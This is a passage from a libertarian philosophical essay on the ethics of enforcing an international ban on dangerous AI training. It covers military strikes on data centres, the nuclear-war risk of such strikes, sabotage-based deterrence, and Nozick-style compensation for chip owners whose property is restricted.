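A catastrophe exception could permit their deaths. If it allows killing one person only to avert at least 1,000 deaths, a strike that kills 180 people must avert 180,000 expected deaths, which means lowering the risk of extinction by 0.00225 percentage points. Even if the risk is only 0.12 per cent, as the sceptics estimate, a strike that removed a fiftieth of it would meet this threshold. If the required ratio were 20,000 to 1, the strike would have to lower the risk by 0.045 percentage points, more than a third of the sceptics' total. These figures assume that the developer could not rebuild and that nobody would retaliate.

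The strike must also be necessary. Training a large model often takes months, so the attacking government would usually have time to warn the neighbours, or to cut the power supply instead of bombing the building. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A libertarian should want a stricter rule. If waiting a day for people to leave would not let the developer finish the system, the government must wait, even if this inconveniences the mission.

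Rothbard would forbid the strike if any bystander would die, and he would presumably let the neighbours use force against the bombers.

### States that never signed

Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky accepted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would bomb non-signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that Israel had acted unlawfully and without the authority of any treaty. The reader knew of no treaty that authorised force against a non-signatory that had not attacked first. Nuclear weapons had also spread less than many experts feared, although no group of countries had ever signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

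Others thought the proposal less unusual. One argued that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built biological weapons could also expect retaliation, possibly including military force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and cite precedents including the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These examples show that governments sometimes use force this way, but they don't establish that doing so is permissible.

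Whether a country has signed the treaty matters less to a libertarian than to an international lawyer. A householder may tackle an arsonist without his consent, and people threatened by a developer in another country may likewise defend themselves without his government's agreement. But a signature also does little to justify coercion, because a government that signs a treaty does not waive the rights of a film studio owner in its territory who has agreed to nothing. A ban therefore needs an exception to those rights to restrict harmless owners of chips, whether or not their country has signed.

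The draft's rules on withdrawal raise the same problem. A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and the machines it uses to make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues sensibly want to stop a government from leaving in order to race ahead, but the rule would take chips from people who had never intended to train a dangerous system, so the defence argument could not justify it.

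A rule that lets one country strike on its own assessment also lets others do so. The draft gives this permission only to its members, but Yudkowsky's reason for a strike would apply to any government that honestly believed a foreign data centre might kill everyone. Independent review before an attack is therefore more important, at least when there is time for it.

### The risk of nuclear war

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his plan would cause a nuclear war. But people can fear both dangers and weigh them in the same calculation.

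Let q be the probability that a strike starts a nuclear war, N the number of people the war would kill, and d the reduction in the probability of extinction that the strike achieves. If every death counts equally, the strike saves more lives than it costs only if

d × 8 billion > q × N.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people and a strike has a 2 per cent chance of starting one. The strike would then cause 40 million expected deaths. To prevent more expected deaths than that in a world of about 8 billion people, it must lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. On the sceptics' estimate, the strike would not meet that threshold even if it removed the whole risk from AI. On an estimate of 5 per cent, it would meet the threshold if it removed more than a tenth of the risk.

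A ratio threshold makes nuclear risk much harder to justify. If at least 1,000 lives must be saved for each person killed, saving everyone alive would justify at most 8 million expected killings. A strike would then be justified only if its chance of starting this war were at most 0.4 per cent.

But the retaliating government would be the one launching the missiles, so on Gewirth's principle of the intervening action it would be responsible for the deaths instead of the attackers. It is hard to believe that the attackers could ignore millions of deaths they had foreseen. A more reasonable view is that they must count these deaths in full, but need not multiply them by 1,000 as if they were their own killings. The first calculation would still apply, and it already rules out many strikes.

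One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Yudkowsky's plan made sense if the chance of extinction was more than 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" if it was less than 20 per cent. Whether the plan makes sense depends on how much a strike would reduce that risk, not on the total risk. The critic had a better argument about China, whose government regards AI as a central goal and might rebuild after each attack. If each strike had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, 20 strikes would have a 33 per cent chance of starting one. The strikes would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points to save more lives than they took.

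Another reader replied that China's leaders are not suicidal and might come to fear the technology too. Others on the forum cited Israel's strikes on the Osirak reactor in Iraq and, in 2007, on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Neither strike led to a war, but in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

The draft treaty deals with China by making it a founding member, which seems more promising than military strikes against it. Russia would still be a problem if it refused to join. Yudkowsky used this case to argue for clear warnings, because war would be most likely if Russia wrongly expected the allies to back down. That is true, but a clear warning reduces the danger only if Russia believes it and would rather give up the data centre than go to war.

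### If the ban fails

A ban that failed would infringe many people's rights and might save nobody. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore argue that the ban must be worldwide. On these estimates, a government could achieve little by coercing its own developers while other countries carried on.

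Better methods could also defeat the ban, even if every government obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years, so a developer could stay within the limit of 10²⁴ operations and train a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. If this continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such models. This is the best argument for the research ban, since without it the cap would have to keep falling until it covered computers in people's homes. But the research ban would restrict researchers who endanger nobody by themselves, and a few of them might be enough to develop a new method.

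Even a temporary delay could be worth a great deal if Yudkowsky is right that everyone will otherwise die soon. A ten-year delay would then be equivalent to preventing about 2 billion deaths, and a ban that collapsed after two years would be equivalent to preventing about 400 million. If the risk is lower, a short delay is worth much less, unless researchers use the time to make the systems safer.

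The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current models, which means a country that broke the agreement could start training new models quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would infringe far more property rights. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might consider abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

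### Liberty and the critics

In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent warned of "GPU imperialism" and of medical advances that would come too late. He thought Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged at that level of risk, but that everyone would support them if the risk was above 50 per cent. Another reader answered that 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million. This justifies restrictions that do little harm, but not every part of the plan. If a war would kill 2 billion people, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would outweigh at most a 4 per cent chance of starting that war.

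Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor training, concentrate chips in a few places and track researchers. They reply that building superintelligence would create a greater danger of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control it. That concern is serious, but it applies only if someone can build a superintelligence that obeys its owner. If Yudkowsky is right that any superintelligence would kill everyone, there would be no tyrant, so the reply works best for readers who doubt his main premise.

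They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own citizens. Few libertarians will find this reassuring. The proposed limits on what officials may do and the requirement that countries watch one another are more useful, but even these would not give an ordinary researcher a way to challenge an order against her.

The agreement would last indefinitely, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years and there are strong controls on misuse. They add that leaders may also want to deal with problems such as unemployment first. A catastrophe exception would not allow that delay, because unemployment does not threaten everyone's life.

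### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium because armies would want the dangerous capabilities it was meant to prevent, and no country would trust the others to stop. They expect governments to deter one another by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

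A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. If the project looked dangerous, it could secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be a later option, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

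Secretly sabotaging a training run would satisfy the defence argument better than an airstrike, because it could stop a dangerous developer without harming the neighbours. An attack on a power station, though, could still cut off a hospital's electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage rivals that might lose control of their AI, but also rivals that might keep control and become dominant. The first kind of project may endanger everyone, but a developer who only makes his country stronger has not yet attacked anybody, so sabotaging him would require some evidence that his government would use that strength to violate people's rights.

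Under deterrence, any government may decide for itself that a project is too dangerous, without the public statement or review that the draft treaty provides for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a stable standoff would require each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other was doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make secret sabotage impossible. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles, and the danger of war would be much the same as under Yudkowsky's plan. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage will lead governments to accept inspections first.

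## What is owed to those whose rights are infringed

Any serious effort to stop dangerous AI training would impose losses on some harmless people. Suppose a catastrophe exception permits a government to seal a film studio's chips. The studio may have no right to keep the inspectors out but still be entitled to compensation from the government.

### Why a justified infringement can leave a debt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. She finds a locked, empty cabin, breaks in through a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone thinks she should have frozen to death outside, but most people think she owes the owner for the damage.

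An American court reached a similar result in Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Minnesota when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The court agreed that staying was prudent but still made the shipping company pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

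In the example of the father who drives across his neighbour's land, Thomson took a debt of this kind as evidence that the owner's right survives the emergency. In another example, from her *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on an absent owner's porch. She thinks strangers may break open the box but must later offer the owner at least some of what this cost him, though he may decline.

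One could object that people who gain from an emergency should bear its costs, whether or not they infringed anyone's right. That would explain why the hiker owes money, since she survived and the owner lost his chairs. It explains the drug case less well, because the strangers gain nothing by saving the child and still have to pay.

Thomson also considers an owner who refuses when the strangers telephone him. She thinks it matters how much he values the thing they need. If they could save a life by snapping an ordinary toothpick on his desk, his refusal would count for little, but it might count for more if they had to destroy the last photograph of his dead mother. Chips are more like the toothpick, because the studio can buy new ones with the money, whereas no payment could replace a researcher's years in prison.

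### Nozick's principle of compensation

The debts in these cases arise from infringing a right that its owner plainly has. Nozick's principle of compensation concerns people who are themselves imposing a risk, and Nozick arrives at it in stages:

1. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive, they become safer, but he has to pay for taxis in a society where nearly everyone depends on cars.
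2. Nobody can tell in advance whether he would have caused a crash, and it seems unfair that he should bear the whole cost of this ignorance. The people who gain security should make it up to him.
3. But they cannot owe this to everyone they stop. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger is owed nothing, and neither is a manufacturer whose neighbours forbid him to use a dangerous process.
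4. Perhaps only people who lose an ordinary and important activity, such as driving, should be compensated. This depends too much on how one describes the activity, since Russian roulette is also a way of having fun, and the dangerous process is a way of earning a living.
5. A better question is whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. The manufacturer is not disadvantaged if he loses his most profitable option but has other profitable ones. If he had no other way to earn a living, he might be.

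The principle therefore covers only disadvantages, which can come to much less than full compensation. Full compensation would leave a person no worse off than if nobody had interfered. Suppose the epileptic spends $3,000 a year on taxis and loses $5,000 a year that he used to win in amateur car races. He would need $8,000 a year to be fully compensated, but Nozick's principle would probably give him only $3,000, because most people do not win money by racing.

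Nozick also had to explain why the others need not bargain with the driver and pay whatever he demands. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer gets something he would not have had if the seller did not exist, whereas someone who pays another person not to endanger him gets only the safety he would have had anyway. Nozick compares this to a protection racket and concludes that the driver may claim compensation for his disadvantage but may not charge what frightened people would pay. The same rule would prevent an AI company from starting a dangerous project in order to charge people for its abandonment.

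The principle also limits bans. If people would gain less from the extra security than the driver would lose, they will not be willing to pay him enough, and Nozick thinks they should then let him drive. He admits he has not worked out the details, and he never supplies the theory of disadvantage that the principle needs.

### Property rules and liability rules

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack interprets Nozick using a distinction from legal theory between property rules and liability rules. If a property rule protects your car, your neighbour may not take it unless you agree. He may take it without asking if only a liability rule protects it, provided he pays for your loss.

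On Mack's reading, Nozick's chapter on risk treats a right in itself as no more than a claim under a liability rule. Three conditions can make it as strong as a claim under a property rule: no payment could make up for the loss, as when the act would kill someone; people would live in fear of the act even though they knew they would be paid; or the parties can negotiate beforehand, which is usually possible and is the best way to find a fair price. Nozick thinks none of these conditions protects people who use moderately risky methods of enforcing their rights, so a protection agency may stop them if it compensates them.

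This weaker idea of a right fits Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons better than one might expect. If the argument shows only that nobody may impose a net loss on one person for the sake of others, then enough money removes the objection. But on that reading, the argument also fails to rule out a stranger confiscating a man's cigarettes and leaving him healthier, since the man suffers no net loss, and Nozick certainly thought that the man had a right to smoke. As Mack points out, Nozick returns later in the book to property rules, under which owning a thing means deciding what happens to it.

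A catastrophe exception could avoid weakening every right in this way by replacing the property rule with a liability rule only while the emergency lasted. In ordinary times, the film studio could refuse any offer for its chips. During the catastrophe, it would lose that veto but keep its claim to payment.

### Barnett, Wolff and Childs on paying for what one takes

Several anarchists attacked Nozick's use of compensation soon after his book appeared. In *Whither anarchy?* (1977), Barnett argued that compensation cannot make aggression permissible, because only the holder of a right can give it up. On this view, a burglar who leaves payment for what he takes still violates the owner's rights.

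Warren thinks this slightly misreads Nozick, who claimed only that payment can make some restraints on risky conduct permissible, not that people may take whatever they like and pay afterwards. But Warren thinks a related objection survives. In a free market, a just price is whatever the buyer and seller agree on, so if the owner never agreed, a libertarian has no obvious way to say what the just price would have been. Nozick thought that any method other than actual negotiation would be "highly inaccurate".

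This objection is weaker than it may seem. Barnett agrees that the victim of a theft is entitled to compensation, so somebody has to estimate the loss even when the owner never named a price. Courts routinely make such estimates after car crashes. Compensation based on a rough estimate is usually better for the victim than no compensation.

Barnett's main argument also has less force against a catastrophe exception than against Nozick. Nozick needed compensation to help make the restraint permissible. Under a catastrophe exception, the need to save everyone makes the taking permissible, and compensation settles what is still owed. Someone can therefore agree with Barnett that compensation never justifies a taking and still think the government should pay it.

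Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, made a broader complaint. He thought that rights as strong as Nozick's should rule out every boundary crossing without consent, whatever the payment. Wolff considered this "a crazy conclusion", since people would hardly be able to move for fear of encroaching on one another, and he believed that Nozick had seen this and compromised. But in Wolff's view, Nozick then had only his intuition to go on in deciding how far to compromise and how much people should pay. Wolff compared the result to the system in Anglo-Saxon England under which a killer paid his victim's family a fixed sum.

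Roy Childs, a free-market anarchist, mocked the form of the compensation. Nozick's protection agency compensates outsiders with its own services, so Childs wrote that people who wanted nothing to do with a state are given "nothing less than the State" and cannot turn it down. Warren corrects him about refusal, because Nozick seems to let outsiders decline the services. But Nozick would then have to say that the agency has not wronged those who refuse. Cash would be easier to defend, since people can spend it on what they want. A government that closed a laboratory and offered its owners free use of an approved AI model would be open to the same mockery.

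### A hypothetical $10 billion cluster

The choice of standard can change the compensation owed by billions of dollars. Suppose a firm has bought a cluster of chips for $10 billion, which is also what other AI companies would pay for it. The firm expects to recover that money and make $20 billion in profit by training a new model. A government then bans the training. The firm can still sell the cluster for $7 billion to companies that will use it for permitted work, such as designing drugs.

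The firm expected to receive $30 billion without the ban and gets $7 billion with it, so full compensation is $23 billion. Because Nozick assumes that people take reasonable steps to limit their losses, the firm would get no more than $23 billion if it refused to sell the chips and left them idle.

Market compensation, Nozick's term for the price the parties would have agreed on beforehand, would be at least $23 billion, because the firm would not have accepted less and people who feared for their lives might have paid far more. An alternative is to pay only for the fall in the cluster's market value, from $10 billion to $7 billion. Under Nozick's principle, a firm with other profitable businesses would get nothing, because it is like the manufacturer who has to give up his best option.

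The government might also seal the cluster so that nobody could use it for anything, and the firm would then lose the $7 billion as well. Nozick's principle covers only the ban on the risky activity, so stopping the firm from selling the chips for harmless work is a separate infringement, for which the firm could claim the full $7 billion.

| Standard | The firm may sell the cluster | The government seals the cluster |
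|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $23 billion | $30 billion |
| Market compensation | At least $23 billion | At least $30 billion |
| Fall in market value | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Disadvantage only | Nothing | $7 billion |

Thomson's "some, if not all" of the cost could mean almost any of these figures, which differ mostly because of the $20 billion of profit. A harmless firm has a good claim to that profit, since it would have earned it by trading with willing customers, but a firm that could earn it only by exposing everyone to a serious risk of death has no more claim to it than a robber has to the money he expected to find in the safe.

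### Developers who were dangerous and developers who were not

If training a system was dangerous enough to justify stopping the developer in self-defence, he is owed nothing for being stopped. He must bear the $3 billion loss on his chips because he bought them for a purpose he had no right to pursue. Mack makes a similar point about Nozick's protection agencies in his notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people's rights against an unreliable procedure are protected by property rules, they may suppress that procedure without owing compensation. The developer could still claim for unnecessary damage, for example if soldiers burned down a data centre when they could have switched it off.

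Nozick's principle applies to milder risks, and even then large companies would rarely get much compensation. Some of their staff have a better claim to it. An engineer who earned $500,000 a year training models and can earn $150,000 writing other software is worse off, but hardly disadvantaged compared with most people. A technician who moved to a remote town to work at its only data centre, and can find no other job there, may well be disadvantaged. The people who gain from the ban should at least pay for her to retrain or move.

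The hardest case is a developer whose system would have proved safe. Mack notes that Nozick never asks what is owed to a reliable protection agency that the dominant agency shut down because nobody had proved it was reliable. If only actual danger counts, the safe developer threatened nobody, and the government owes him the full $23 billion. If the evidence at the time counts, he was imposing an unacceptable risk as far as anyone could tell, and may be owed nothing.

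Neither answer seems right in every case. Suppose a man points a toy gun at a shopkeeper, who knocks him down. The man was harmless, but he can hardly complain about his bruises. Now suppose the shopkeeper mistakes a customer's umbrella for a rifle in the dark and knocks her down. He should pay her medical bills, even if his mistake was reasonable. The difference is that the man was responsible for seeming dangerous and the customer was not.

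A developer who told investors that his system might overpower humanity, and hid his test results from inspectors, is more like the man with the toy gun. One who shared his evidence but was caught by a rule that could not distinguish his work from more dangerous work is more like the customer. If a six-month halt costs the second developer $2 billion and inspectors find that his system is safe, it seems fair for the government to reimburse him. The prospect of payment would also give developers a reason to help inspectors, and give officials a reason not to order halts on weak evidence.

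A permanent ban makes this harder, because nobody may ever find out which systems were safe. A government could promise to pay later if new research shows that a design was safe. But if it has also banned the research, that promise is worth very little, and the government should instead pay the developers who looked least dangerous at the start.

### Whether survival is itself compensation

A government might reply that it has already compensated everyone by keeping them alive. On Nozick's definition, this could be true. If everyone would certainly have died without the ban, the firm's owners are no worse off for losing their profits, since they would not have lived to spend them. A smaller risk would still reduce the compensation owed. If there was a 50 per cent chance that the system would kill everyone before the firm had earned anything, the $30 billion it hoped for had an expected value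 of $15 billion, and full compensation falls from $23 billion to $8 billion.

The compensation owed also depends on who owns the firm. If it had a million shareholders, each would lose $23,000. If a life counts as $10 million, a ban that lowered a shareholder's risk of death by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 to her, far more than she lost. On the sceptics' estimate, a ban that removed the whole 0.12 per cent risk would be worth only $12,000 to each shareholder, who would still be owed $11,000. A founder who owned a tenth of the firm would lose $2.3 billion, and a small reduction in his risk of death would offset almost none of that.

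Someone whose property is taken to save his life still seems to be owed money, even when survival is worth more to him than what he lost. Suppose two hikers are trapped by a storm, and one burns the other's $1,000 wooden skis to keep them both from freezing. The owner is better off than if he had died, but it would still be unfair for him to bear the whole cost of saving two people, so his companion should offer him about $500.

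Nozick gives a reason for this when he objects to letting people cross boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. Full compensation leaves the owner where he was, so the other party keeps the entire benefit of the exchange. If the chip owners' own survival counts as full compensation, they bear the whole loss and everyone else survives for free. If harmless firms lost $23 billion in total, 8 billion people could share the cost and repay them for less than $3 each.

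### Epstein's forced exchanges and the taxpayer

Collecting the $3 from people who refuse to pay is another infringement, unless something justifies it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein has a theory that would allow it. Reason's *Taking Issue with the State*, a review of his book *Takings*, explains that Epstein gives government one power that private individuals lack, the power to make people sell or buy. His reason is that voluntary exchange alone would fail to produce many public goods, including the protection of rights (Hummel 1987). Under his theory, the government must pay the full value of what it takes, in cash or in kind, and divide the gains among everyone in proportion to their existing wealth.

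In *One Step Beyond Nozick's Minimal State* (2005), Epstein argues that Nozick overlooked how much forced exchanges can achieve. He says the payment in such an exchange should leave the owner better off "by his own lights". On this view, a ban could be a pair of forced exchanges in which the harmless firm gives up its training in return for money, and taxpayers provide that money in return for safety.

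A follower of Nozick cannot accept this as it stands, because he thinks the state has no permissions that individuals lack. The rule for dividing the gains is also awkward when the gain is survival. If two people each gain a life worth $10 million, and one is ten times richer, the poorer one would have to hand over most of her gain to make the division proportional to wealth. The rule makes more sense if one measures each person's gain by what he would pay to survive, since the rich would pay more. A tax in proportion to wealth might then be about right.

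Mack found that Nozick's own chapter on risk leads to a similar argument for taxation. If people's rights over their money are protected only by a liability rule, a government may tax them without their consent, as long as the protection it gives them is worth at least as much as the tax. Mack asked Nozick around 1980 whether he had anticipated this, and Nozick said he had not.

Both arguments are hard to apply to sceptics. Someone who is sure that AI is harmless gains nothing from a ban in her own view, so even a $3 tax leaves her worse off. A government could say that she is mistaken about the benefit, but neither Epstein nor Nozick measures compensation that way. The government would therefore need a catastrophe exception to tax her.

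The tax would then have to meet the same threshold as any other infringement, because compensating the firms with tax money only moves their loss to taxpayers. If the tax were $23 billion and the required ratio 1,000 to 1, the ban would have to avert at least $23 trillion of harm, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. At 20,000 to 1, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. A libertarian could accept this tax and still reject taxes for lesser goods, because few of those could meet either ratio.

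Before taxing anyone else, the government should collect what it can from the developers who created the danger. If a householder smashes her neighbour's greenhouse to reach an arsonist, the arsonist ought to pay for the glass. If he has no money, or the police have not caught him, the householder should pay the neighbour first and try to recover the money from him later. Soares wants AI companies to pay for the risk in advance, which would require putting a price on extinction. Making them pay afterwards for a film studio's chips would be simpler, because a court would need only the receipts. If a dangerous developer's own cluster sold for $7 billion, that money could compensate the owners who posed no danger before taxpayers contributed.
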